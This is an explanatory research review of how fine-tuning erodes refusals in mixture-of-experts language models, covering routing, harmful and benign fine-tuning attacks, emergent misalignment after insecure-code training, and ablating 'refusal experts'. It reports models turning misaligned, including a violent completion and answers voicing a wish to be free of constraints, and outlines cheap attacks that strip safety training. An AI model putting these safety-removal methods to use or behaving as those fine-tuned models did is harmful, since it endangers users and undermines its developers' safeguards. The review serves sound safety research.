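# Safety degradation from fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models

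## How mixture-of-experts models route tokens and why fine-tuning can weaken refusals

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a language model in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A dense model uses all its parameters to process every token. The MoE design lets developers add parameters without a matching rise in computation per token, and many widely used models have it, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Developers train both MoE and dense models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, can weaken those refusals even when nobody intends it. In an MoE model, fine-tuning can do this by changing which experts process a harmful request, which cannot happen in a dense model.

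### The layer, step by step

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, the hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector on its own. An MoE layer keeps the attention part and replaces the single feed-forward network with a set of them, the experts, plus a small router. In most models the router is one matrix, $W_r$, with a row for each expert. For a token with hidden state $h$, the computation runs as follows:

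1. The router multiplies the hidden state by its matrix, $r = W_r h$. The result is one number per expert, the router logits.
2. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one: $p_i = e^{r_i} / \sum_j e^{r_j}$.
3. The router keeps the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities. Call this set $T$.
4. Only the experts in $T$ process the hidden state, and the layer adds up their outputs, each with a weight $w_i$:

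$$y = \sum_{i \in T} w_i \, \mathrm{FFN}_i(h)$$

In the simplest version, the weight is the probability, $w_i = p_i$. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives this version as the generic MoE layer. The layer then adds $y$ to $h$ and passes the sum on.

For example, in a layer with four experts and $k = 2$, router logits of 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.1 for a token give softmax probabilities of about 0.45, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.07. Experts 1 and 2 run, and the layer's output is 0.45 times the first expert's output plus 0.28 times the second's. Expert 3 contributes nothing, although its logit is only 0.3 below that of expert 2. If the token is part of a training set, expert 3 also receives no gradient from it, because it did not run.

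Models differ in how they weight the experts they keep. The two weights above sum to 0.73. Some models rescale them to sum to one, which gives about 0.62 and 0.38. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open-weight MoE model with eight experts per layer and $k = 2$, gets the same weights by picking the top two logits first and applying the softmax only to those (*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, 2026). A few models don't use a softmax. Moonlight, for example, scores each expert separately with a sigmoid function and adds a learned bias when it ranks them.

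Every MoE layer chooses experts separately for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 experts in all, and each token is routed to eight experts per layer. A harmful request consists of many tokens, each with its own path through the layers, so saying that the request "reaches an expert" is shorthand. At most, we can say how often its tokens are routed to that expert.

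### Shared experts

Many recent models add one or more shared experts, which process every token whatever the router decides. Dai and colleagues introduced them into their design because tokens that go to different experts often need the same common knowledge, and several experts then end up learning it separately. A shared expert can hold that knowledge once and leave the routed experts free to specialise. The layer's output becomes

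$$y = \sum_{s} \mathrm{FFN}^{\text{shared}}_s(h) + \sum_{i \in T} w_i \, \mathrm{FFN}_i(h)$$

Designers lower the number of routed experts per token by the number of shared ones to keep computation constant. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) lists shared experts in the DeepSeek models from V2 to V4, Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2, Llama 4 and one version of Gemma 4, among others. The design is common but far from universal, as the following configurations from *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) show. These five models recur in research on fine-tuning and safety.

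| Model | Parameters, total / active per token (billions) | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Weights rescaled to sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.9 / 1.3 | 64 | 8 | 0 | no |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3 / 2.7 | 60 | 4 | 1 | no |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 / 2.7 | 64 | 6 | 2 | no |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9 / 4.2 | 32 | 4 | 0 | yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 / 3.4 | 128 | 8 | 0 | yes |

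In Qwen1.5-MoE, the shared expert processes every token, but a sigmoid gate scales its output, so its contribution varies.

### Safety training and fine-tuning

A model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text, including a request for instructions to do harm. Developers therefore train it further on example instructions with good responses, and usually also with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between responses to steer the training. Some of this training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The result is called an aligned model. Its refusals are a learned tendency in the same weights that produce all its other behavior. A prompt written to get around these refusals, called a jailbreak, can succeed without any change to the weights.

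Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the target responses in a user-supplied dataset more probable given their prompts. In full fine-tuning, every parameter may change. If the aligned model has parameters $\Phi_0$, training searches for a change $\Delta\Phi$ that maximises the log-probability of the target responses under $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$. This objective has no separate term for refusals, so when the dataset contains no harmful requests, it doesn't measure whether the model still refuses them.

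LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the common cheaper method. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and train a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $m$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $q$ columns and $A$ has $q$ rows and $m$ columns, where the rank $q$ is much smaller than $d$ or $m$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. With $q = 8$, the two small matrices together have 65,536 entries, about 0.4% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, one can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and serve the model with no extra computation. Hu and colleagues attached the small matrices only to attention weights in their experiments. In an MoE model one may also attach them to the experts or the router, and this choice determines which parts of the model fine-tuning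 can alter directly.

Benign fine-tuning means further training on harmless data, such as dialogue summaries or database queries. Harmful fine-tuning uses data that contains harmful examples, either alone or mixed into an ordinary dataset.

### How little data it takes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues made this a research problem with their finding in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public fine-tuning service and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat from its released weights. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5, and the main measure was the share of responses with the worst grade.

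Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Five gradient steps on ten harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and training on a hundred raised it to 80.0%. Another attack used ten examples with no toxic content. They taught the model that it was an "absolutely obedient agent" and trained it to begin its answers to harmless requests with a fixed phrase of compliance. With the matching prompt at test time, the harmfulness rate reached 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2.

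Fine-tuning on benign data weakens safety less, but it is more relevant to most people who fine-tune models. One pass over Alpaca, a popular dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly, a similar dataset, weakened both models' safety somewhat less. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the safety loss worse.

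These models are old now, but newer dense ones have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered unsafely rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Their recipe was a harsh one: the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% in the same run, so the figure probably overstates what careful training would do. With LoRA the unsafe share after 100 examples was only 2.4%, though it climbed to 44.8% after 5,000. (The "routing" in that title is a metaphor for how a dense model's later layers turn a recognised danger into a refusal. It has nothing to do with an MoE router.)

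Guo and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned model could still recognize harmful requests, and it seems that it could. For a version of Llama with extra safety training, fine-tuning on 100 benign examples brought the share of unsafe answers to 59.6%. Starting the model's answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut that share to 2.1%. The phrase contains no information about harm, so the model must still have had most of what it needed to refuse.

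From here on, "harmfulness score" means the percentage of responses to a set of harmful requests that a judge model marks unsafe. Qi and colleagues used the same term for an average grade from 1 to 5. Scores from different judges and request sets are not directly comparable.

### Who has to deal with it

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service controls the training procedure and can test the result, but its customers choose the data. Screening that data offers limited protection. In 2023, OpenAI's filter let through all 100 of the plainly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded, and their "obedient agent" examples passed every filter they tried. Screening can't help with benign data either, because it contains no harmful examples to detect.

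A firm that adapts an open-weight model to its own product controls both the data and the training, and the danger is that it won't test whether the model is still safe. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes an aligned model into a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original safety training, and never checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

Developers who release weights have the least control over fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads the model can train it on any data, and the developer cannot inspect that data or test the result. Any protection therefore has to be built into the weights before release.

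### Two ways an MoE model could lose its refusals

Return to the four-expert layer, and suppose that the token belongs to a harmful request and that expert 2 helps the model refuse.

Fine-tuning might change which experts process the token. If the third logit rises from 1.2 to 1.6 and the others stay the same, the probabilities become roughly 0.41, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.06. These changes are modest, but experts 1 and 3 now run instead of experts 1 and 2. Expert 2's weights no longer affect this token, even if they are unchanged from the aligned model.

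The model may also behave differently even if the token still goes to experts 1 and 2. Training may have changed expert 2 so that its output no longer makes refusal more likely, or changed the attention layers, which refusal can also depend on.

The remedy depends on whether fine-tuning changed the routing, the experts' weights, or both. Restoring the old routing would undo the damage from rerouting but would not repair the experts' weights. A shared expert is vulnerable only to changes in its weights, since the router cannot bypass it. Both kinds of damage can occur together because the router's logits depend on the hidden state as well as on the router's matrix. A change in attention or in an earlier layer's experts can therefore redirect tokens even if the router's own weights do not change.

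Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) favour the first explanation in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*. They found that fine-tuning on either harmful or benign data moved the routing of harmful requests away from that of the aligned model, a shift they call safety routing drift. Three other studies give reasons to take the second explanation seriously. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, found that routing mostly follows a request's topic and that a model can lose its refusals with its routing nearly unchanged. *RARE* (2026) similarly reports that routing differs less between a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request than between two different requests. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, conclude that part of the refusal signal lies outside the experts, possibly in attention.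 None of these three studied ordinary fine-tuning, so they show that the second explanation is possible but not that it describes a typical fine-tuning run.

### Two opposite meanings of "safety-critical expert"

The phrase "safety-critical expert" has two nearly opposite meanings in these papers. *SAFEx* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses it for experts that help the model recognise harmful content or refuse it. When some of these are switched off, the model refuses less. Kim and colleagues follow that usage. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for experts that are active more often when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model refuses the same underlying request, and treats these as the experts that need repair.

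The advice to "freeze the safety-critical experts during fine-tuning" is sensible in the first sense of the term, but in the second sense it would preserve the experts that Liang and colleagues want to retrain. Using two separate terms avoids this confusion. A *refusal expert* is one whose activity supports refusal of harmful requests. A *jailbreak-activated expert* is one that the model uses more when it is successfully jailbroken than when it refuses.

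## How much safety sparse models lose compared with dense ones

Researchers also call MoE models sparse because each token uses only a small part of their weights. This could limit the damage from fine-tuning, since most of the model should stay unchanged if the new data never reaches most of the experts, but the evidence for this is weak. Small MoE models have often lost less safety than small dense ones, usually by a few percentage points. But Mixtral 8x7B lost more than its dense relative, and very large MoE models can become broadly misaligned after training only on insecure code.

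### Three outcomes to keep apart

The harmfulness score measures a model's compliance with dangerous requests. Harmful fine-tuning raises this score most directly, but a fair comparison of its effect on sparse and dense models is missing. Kim and colleagues, who described safety routing drift, and Meng and colleagues both use fine-tuning attacks to test defences for MoE models, so their results don't show whether dense models would have lost more safety.

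Training on maths data, which contains nothing harmful, can raise the same score, but by less. This is the only setting where researchers have compared dense and MoE models in pairs.

Emergent misalignment is a different symptom. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving harmful answers to harmless questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it might suggest violence when asked for a quick way to make money.

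A model can have this problem and still refuse harmful requests. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and compared the resulting model with one trained on secure code. Accuracy on a deception test was 26.9% for the insecure version and 50.0% for the secure one. On a test of harmful requests, they refused 98.1% and 99.0% of the time, so checking only refusals would have missed nearly all of the change. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) track refusals separately from eight kinds of misbehaviour and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can misbehave in very different ways.

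### Maths training in four pairs of models

*Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned* (Yan, Xu and He, 2025), later retitled *When Thinking Backfires*, comes closest to a controlled comparison. Yan, Xu and He paired each of four dense models with an MoE model, matching training data, release date and active parameters as closely as they could. They then fine-tuned all eight with LoRA on GSM8K, a set of more than 7,400 primary-school maths problems with worked solutions.

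Yan and colleagues gave each model 300 harmful requests before and after training. GPT-4.1 graded the responses from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more counted as a failure. The researchers call the share of failures the misalignment rate, but it measures how often the responses were harmful, not emergent misalignment.

As a control, they also kept the story in each maths problem but replaced the question with one whose answer appears in the text, so the model only had to copy it. The table gives the change in harmfulness score, in percentage points, after each kind of training.

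| Dense model / MoE counterpart | Maths, dense | Maths, MoE | Copying, dense | Copying, MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B / OLMoE | +0.29 | −0.42 | −4.77 | −4.39 |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-30B-A3B | +8.70 | −0.05 | −2.18 | −3.66 |
| Phi3.5-Mini / Phi3.5-MoE | +5.75 | 0.00 | −0.55 | −5.32 |
| Mistral-7B / Mixtral-8x7B | +11.28 | +16.64 | +7.16 | +13.31 |

After maths training, the average rise was 6.51 points for the dense models and 3.60 for the MoE models. The MoE average comes from the paper's main results, which put Mixtral's rise at 14.18 points. The table uses the appendix figure of 16.64, which would make the MoE average about 4.0. On either figure, Mixtral accounts for nearly all of the MoE rise, and the other three MoE models barely changed.

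The averages combine results that vary by model pair. The MoE model did better by 6 to 9 points in the Qwen and Phi pairs, there was almost no difference in the OLMo pair, and the MoE model did worse in the Mistral pair. An earlier version of the paper, with three pairs and a different Qwen MoE model, also covers two smaller maths datasets. Mixtral lost more safety than Mistral on both.

In the copying control, Mixtral's score rose by 13.31 points when it was trained only to copy out answers, which suggests that almost any fine-tuning weakens its safety. Subtracting each model's copying result from its maths result gives an estimate of what maths itself adds, and by that measure the MoE model did better in all four pairs. Outside the Qwen pair, though, the advantage is only about one point, or three responses out of 300. The total rise still matters more to anyone releasing a fine-tuned Mixtral,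 because users are exposed to all of it.

The comparison also depends on how safe the models were before fine-tuning. Mistral-7B already failed on 75.8% of the harmful requests and Mixtral on 34.6%, so Mistral's failure rate could rise by only 24 points. Even after a larger rise, Mixtral would still refuse far more often than Mistral. A small change in the score can therefore reflect either robust refusals or little safety to begin with.

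Yan and colleagues also trained the models on GSM8K(L), a variant with longer worked solutions. The order reversed there, with the MoE models losing more safety on average than the dense ones. They had used GPT-4o-mini to make two versions of this set, one with cleaned-up reasoning and one with correct final answers but added careless habits, such as overconfident claims and after-the-fact justifications. In a check on subsets of this data, the harmfulness score was 39–43% after training on the clean solutions and 63–71% after training on the careless ones. That gap is several times as large as the average difference between dense and MoE models on GSM8K, so a dataset's reasoning style may deserve more attention than the model's architecture.

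The reversal is a strong reason not to assume that the ratio of 6.51 to 3.60 holds generally. The choice of dataset also affected how much safety the dense models lost. After fine-tuning on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, their score on a second collection of harmful requests, HarmBench, rose by an average of 10.27 points, compared with 5.63 for GSM8K. That experiment included no MoE models.

### Small MoE models and insecure code

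Initial evidence on emergent misalignment appears to favour MoE models. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. Sparser models showed less emergent misalignment, and the paper proposes sparsity as a possible way to contain it. The write-up of a later experiment that builds on this work cites a rate of under 1% misaligned answers for Qwen3-30B-A3B, even after full fine-tuning.

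Three models are very few for a correlation, since they would fall in the predicted order one time in six even if sparsity had no effect. They also come from three developers, who trained them differently. The least sparse model, Mixtral, sends each token to two of its eight experts. It is also the model that lost its refusals so easily after maths training, and its weak original safety training could produce the same pattern.

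A hackathon project in January 2026 extended the test to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has about 32 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active per token. The model replaces much of the usual attention with Mamba layers, which compress earlier text into a running summary. The team trained it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, and ran matching controls on secure code. They collected 42,000 answers from 35 checkpoints (saved copies of the model, nearly all from different points in training). No checkpoint gave misaligned answers more than 0.6% of the time, compared with about 20% for GPT-4o in the original experiment.

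The result is less solid than the number of answers suggests. Each condition had only one training run, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers from only nine checkpoints. For the other 26, the team searched for keywords and read suspicious answers themselves, which could miss subtler misbehaviour. The answers also showed a faint signal, with nine from the fully fine-tuned insecure version expressing a wish to be free of constraints and none from the secure version doing so.

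The bigger problem is that the project had no dense model of similar size for comparison. The near-zero rate shows that Nemotron resisted this training, but its experts may not be the reason, because many small dense models resist it too.

### Large MoE models

Schreiber and Goldstein tested a much wider range of models, including 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters and GPT-4o. They trained each open model with LoRA on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained a second copy on secure code as a control. They repeated this with a second random seed.

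The misalignment test used 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, power and violence. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 fully aligned. The sentences don't ask for anything harmful. In one, the speaker has been betrayed by someone they trusted. The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, while the insecure-code version wrote that the speaker tracked the person down with a gun.

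The table shows how far the insecure-code copy scored below the secure-code copy. A positive gap means insecure code did extra harm, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Type | Total parameters (billions) | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | MoE | 671 | +3.06* | +4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | MoE | 671 | +1.34 | +2.29* |
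| Qwen3-235B | MoE | 235 | +1.02* | +1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MoE | 120 | +0.11 | +0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | dense | 70 | +0.99 | +2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | dense | 70 | +0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | MoE | 30 | +0.34 | +1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | MoE | 30 | +0.29 | +0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoE | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | dense | 8 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | dense | 8 | +0.07 | no result |
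| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | dense | 4 | −0.28 | +0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both MoE models, developed emergent misalignment with both seeds. The three models that developed it with one seed are all base models, which have had pretraining but no training as assistants. Most people who worry about losing refusals start from an aligned assistant, so the eight assistants in the table are more relevant to them. Of those eight, only the two with more than 200 billion parameters developed emergent misalignment; the other six have 120 billion or fewer.

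Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion parameters, total size correlated with the gap at r = 0.67 (p = 0.012), so size accounts for about 45% of the variance in the gap. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the advantage Yan and colleagues found for MoE models holds at small scale and that size matters more than architecture.

The first half of that seems fair, with Mixtral as an exception. The second half goes further than the data allows. Every open model above 70 billion parameters in the study is an MoE model, so the study has no large dense model to compare them with, and OpenAI has not published the architecture of GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two largest effects, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, could be driving the correlation. The threshold of 200 billion parameters isn't firm either. They cite work by Casademunt and colleagues that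 cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in two dense models of 24 and 32 billion parameters. Those models must have had a fair amount of it to begin with.

The study does show that an MoE design isn't enough to prevent emergent misalignment, and other experiments support this. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on the same kinds of code and scored their answers to eight open questions from 0 to 100. After fine-tuning on insecure code, Qwen3-235B's score fell from 93.1 to 61.0, and the score of Qwen3.5-397B, a larger MoE model, fell from 88.8 to 53.5.

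In Costa and Vicente's controls, fine-tuning on secure code lowered Qwen3-235B's score to 82.1 and Qwen3.5's to 83.5, but did not lower GPT-4o's or GPT-4.1's. Harmless fine-tuning therefore accounts for over a third of Qwen3-235B's loss. Architecture may not explain the difference between the Qwen and GPT models, since they trained the Qwen models with LoRA and the GPT models through OpenAI's service, which they describe as full fine-tuning.

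Schreiber and Goldstein also trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, and all 12, including the smallest MoE models, scored significantly worse on the unfinished sentences. The correlation with size rose to 0.90. Some of the decline comes from overlap between the training data and the test, because bad advice to patients and sentences about human safety deal with similar subjects. Still, small MoE models' resistance to insecure code does not predict how training on health data will affect them.

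### The compartment hypothesis

The usual explanation for why an MoE model might lose less safety than a dense one is that its experts act as compartments. An expert gets no gradient from tokens it does not process. If code mostly goes to one set of experts and conversations about harm go to another, then training on insecure code should change the first set but not the second. In a dense model, every training token updates weights that all requests use.

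The first step is plausible because Zhang and colleagues found that routing mostly follows a request's topic. Yan and colleagues offer some evidence for the second. They listed the 100 feed-forward neurons most commonly active on maths problems and the 100 most commonly active on harmful requests. Every layer of the dense Qwen3-4B had neurons on both lists, but 83.3% of the layers in the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B had none.

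This is suggestive, but an MoE layer has many more neurons than a dense one, and short lists drawn from a bigger pool overlap less by chance. Yan and colleagues say they would need to intervene on the experts to confirm the explanation. They later measured how maths training changes refusal-related neurons in four dense models but no MoE models, so they have shown entanglement in dense models but have not shown that MoE models lack it.

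The hypothesis also predicts that sparser models should lose less safety, but the large models contradict this. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest gap in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, even though it sends each token to 8 of 256 routed experts in a layer, which makes it sparser than any of the three models in *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B both use 8 of 128 experts per layer, yet only the assistant version of the larger one developed emergent misalignment, so something other than the fraction of experts in use must explain that difference.

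Results from small dense models also count against this explanation. Fine-tuning on insecure code had no clear effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which have no compartments. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Chua and colleagues, who found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in Qwen3-32B, a dense model with about as many total parameters as Qwen3-30B-A3B. If the dense model resists this data too, the experts are not needed to explain why the MoE model does.

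There are good reasons why separate experts might not contain the effects of fine-tuning. Every token passes through the attention layers and any shared experts, and Schreiber and Goldstein, like Yan and colleagues, trained attention weights as well as feed-forward ones. The experts themselves may not be very specialised. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* found that most of Mixtral's experts serve both harmless and harmful prompts, and only a limited subset shows a clear preference. This overlap would fit Mixtral's poor record.

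Emergent misalignment may also depend on weights that many subjects share. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified weights involved in misalignment from one kind of narrow data and removed them before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then caused less misalignment, often even when the new training data came from a different domain. The experiments weren't specific to MoE models, but if the result holds for them, keeping code away from the experts that handle conversation wouldn't help much.

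A version of the hypothesis could still be true, because compartments might reduce the damage somewhat in models of equal size while greater size increases it. One could test this by recording which experts' weights change during training and checking whether the harmful answers come from tokens that use those experts. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Schreiber and Goldstein did so.

### Estimating the risk for a particular model

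Applying these results to another MoE model requires choosing whether to compare it with dense models by active or total parameters. Yan and colleagues matched their pairs roughly by active parameters, so they paired Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active, with a dense model of 4 billion. Matching by total size would pair it with Qwen3-32B, which they did not fine-tune. The comparison then looks different even before fine-tuning. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the two models failed on almost the same share of Yan and colleagues' 300 harmful requests, 7.4% and 7.6%. On HarmBench the MoE model did worse, failing on 10.5% against 4.5% for the dense model.

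Total size seems to predict emergent misalignment better than the number of parameters used per token. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token and Qwen3-235B about 22 billion, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct uses all 70 billion and stayed aligned. But total size and sparsity rise together among the largest models, so their effects are hard to separate.

A model's alignment before fine-tuning is another confound. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with higher initial alignment scores saw those scores fall further after fine-tuning on insecure code (r = −0.60), even after controlling for size. The initial score did not predict the gap between copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code, so well-aligned models may lose more alignment from any fine-tuning. A comparison between a well-aligned MoE model and a poorly aligned dense one could therefore favor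 either model for reasons unrelated to experts.

The evidence also comes from only four pairs from four model families, each evaluated mainly on 300 requests. A fifth pair like Mistral's would cut the MoE models' average advantage to less than two points. No later study seems to have added more matched pairs. A convincing test would train a dense and an MoE model from scratch on the same data, give both the same safety training, and fine-tune them identically.

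Until someone does that, a reasonable guess is that safety will change by at most a few points when a well-aligned MoE model of around 30 billion parameters is trained with LoRA on short, harmless maths data. That guess rests on very few models, and I would not apply it to long reasoning traces, medical data or models of several hundred billion parameters.

The training method can also affect safety more than the architecture does. When Guo and colleagues trained a dense Llama model on 100 harmless examples, LoRA damaged safety far less than full fine-tuning did.

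### Stopping before misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein also found an easy way to reduce emergent misalignment. They saved each model every few steps during a training run of about 40 steps. At each checkpoint, they measured how much of the insecure-code task the model had learned and whether it scored significantly worse than its copy trained on secure code. They calculated how much it had learned by dividing the drop in a code-security score up to that checkpoint by the total drop by the end of training.

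In the seven runs that ended in emergent misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average at the last checkpoint before it appeared. Five of the runs could have been stopped before misalignment appeared with at least 90% of the task learned. The lowest figure was 75.1%, in one of the Qwen3-235B runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% and 100% of the task by step 8 in its two runs, and most of the later training only made it worse.

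Lowering the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. This approach was used because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide intermediate checkpoints for the model.

Early stopping did not work for the medical data. Misalignment appeared after 38.6% of the progress in training loss on average, and no model could reach 90% without becoming misaligned. Early stopping seems to work when the model learns the task first and generalises from it later, which is more likely when the task is very different from the behaviour one wants to protect.

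In these results, "safe" means only that a model did not differ significantly from a copy trained on secure code, and that copy may be less aligned than the original model. Schreiber and Goldstein chose their stopping points by general alignment, not by refusals, so a checkpoint that passes could still comply with more harmful requests than the model did before fine-tuning.

Some of the misalignment may be hidden. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped Qwen3-235B system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, 43–48% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the secure-code copy. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1, however, behaved more like its secure-code copy.

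Corrective training can also leave some misalignment in place. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code and then on up to about 43,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Misalignment on the standard questions declined with more of these examples, but even the largest set did not eliminate it when a system prompt set the model up for coding.

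## Finding which parts of the model support refusal

Protecting refusals during fine-tuning requires knowing which parts of the model they depend on. In an MoE model, the router's choices are easy to record, so researchers can start by checking which experts are active when the model refuses. They have found small sets of experts this way, and disabling them makes several models refuse less. These sets are probably incomplete, because refusal also seems to depend partly on attention. They may also include experts that are active on harmful requests only because they process the topic.

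### Building a list from activation counts

The method in *SAFEx* starts from three groups of prompts. One group contains harmful requests from several public benchmarks, on subjects such as fraud and illegal activity. The second contains jailbreak versions of the same requests, and the third contains harmless prompts. For each group, Lai and colleagues measured how often the model uses each expert. The activation probability of expert $e$ on a set of prompts $X$ is the share of tokens that the router sends to it:

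$$p(e \mid X) = \frac{\text{number of tokens routed to } e}{\text{total number of tokens}}$$

The count includes tokens in the model's response, so an expert can rank highly because it processes the request or because it helps produce the refusal.

A ranking from one batch of prompts depends partly on which prompts are in it. Lai and colleagues therefore drew several samples from each group, listed the most active experts in each sample, and kept only the experts that appeared on every list. This filter is strict, since an expert that makes 80% of the lists has about a one-in-three chance of appearing on all the lists from five independent draws. Repeated sampling also seems to matter, because in Qwen3-30B-A3B, disabling 12 experts chosen this way lowered the refusal rate by 22 points, while disabling 15 chosen without it lowered the rate by only 7.

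Call the stable list for plain harmful requests $R$ and the one for jailbreaks $J$. Lai and colleagues divide the experts into two groups:

$$E_{\text{identify}} = R \cap J, \qquad E_{\text{control}} = R \setminus J$$

The reasoning is that a jailbreak leaves the harmful content in the request but stops the model refusing it. Experts on both lists should therefore help recognise harmful content, and experts that drop off the list under a jailbreak should help produce the refusal. (Liang and colleagues use a similar difference in activation for the opposite purpose, to find jailbreak-activated experts.)

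Lai and colleagues checked the first group with probes, which are linear classifiers that label prompts as harmful or harmless using only one expert's output. Probes on the identified experts consistently outperformed probes on five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions. The identified experts' outputs therefore contain information about harm, but a probe can't show that this information affects whether the model refuses.

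They checked the control group with an ablation, disabling those experts and counting refusals again. The last column of the table gives the refusal rate under jailbreaks with every expert enabled.

| Model | Control experts, out of all routed experts | Refusal rate, intact | Refusal rate, experts disabled | Refusal rate, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
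| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

A loss of about 20 points is a lot for so few experts. But all four models still refused more than half of the requests, so either most of their refusals don't depend on these experts or other parts of the model compensate for the loss.

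The ablation is weaker evidence than the probe because it has no comparison with disabling random experts. The 15-expert variant partly addresses this, but only for one model, and some of the drop might come from disabling any set of frequently used experts. The rules that define the two groups also do not use the harmless prompts. This is a weakness because Lai and colleagues found that activation on harmless prompts looks much like activation on plain harmful ones. An expert that processes any plainly worded prompt, and is less active on convoluted jailbreak text, could end up in the control group even if it has nothing to do with refusal.

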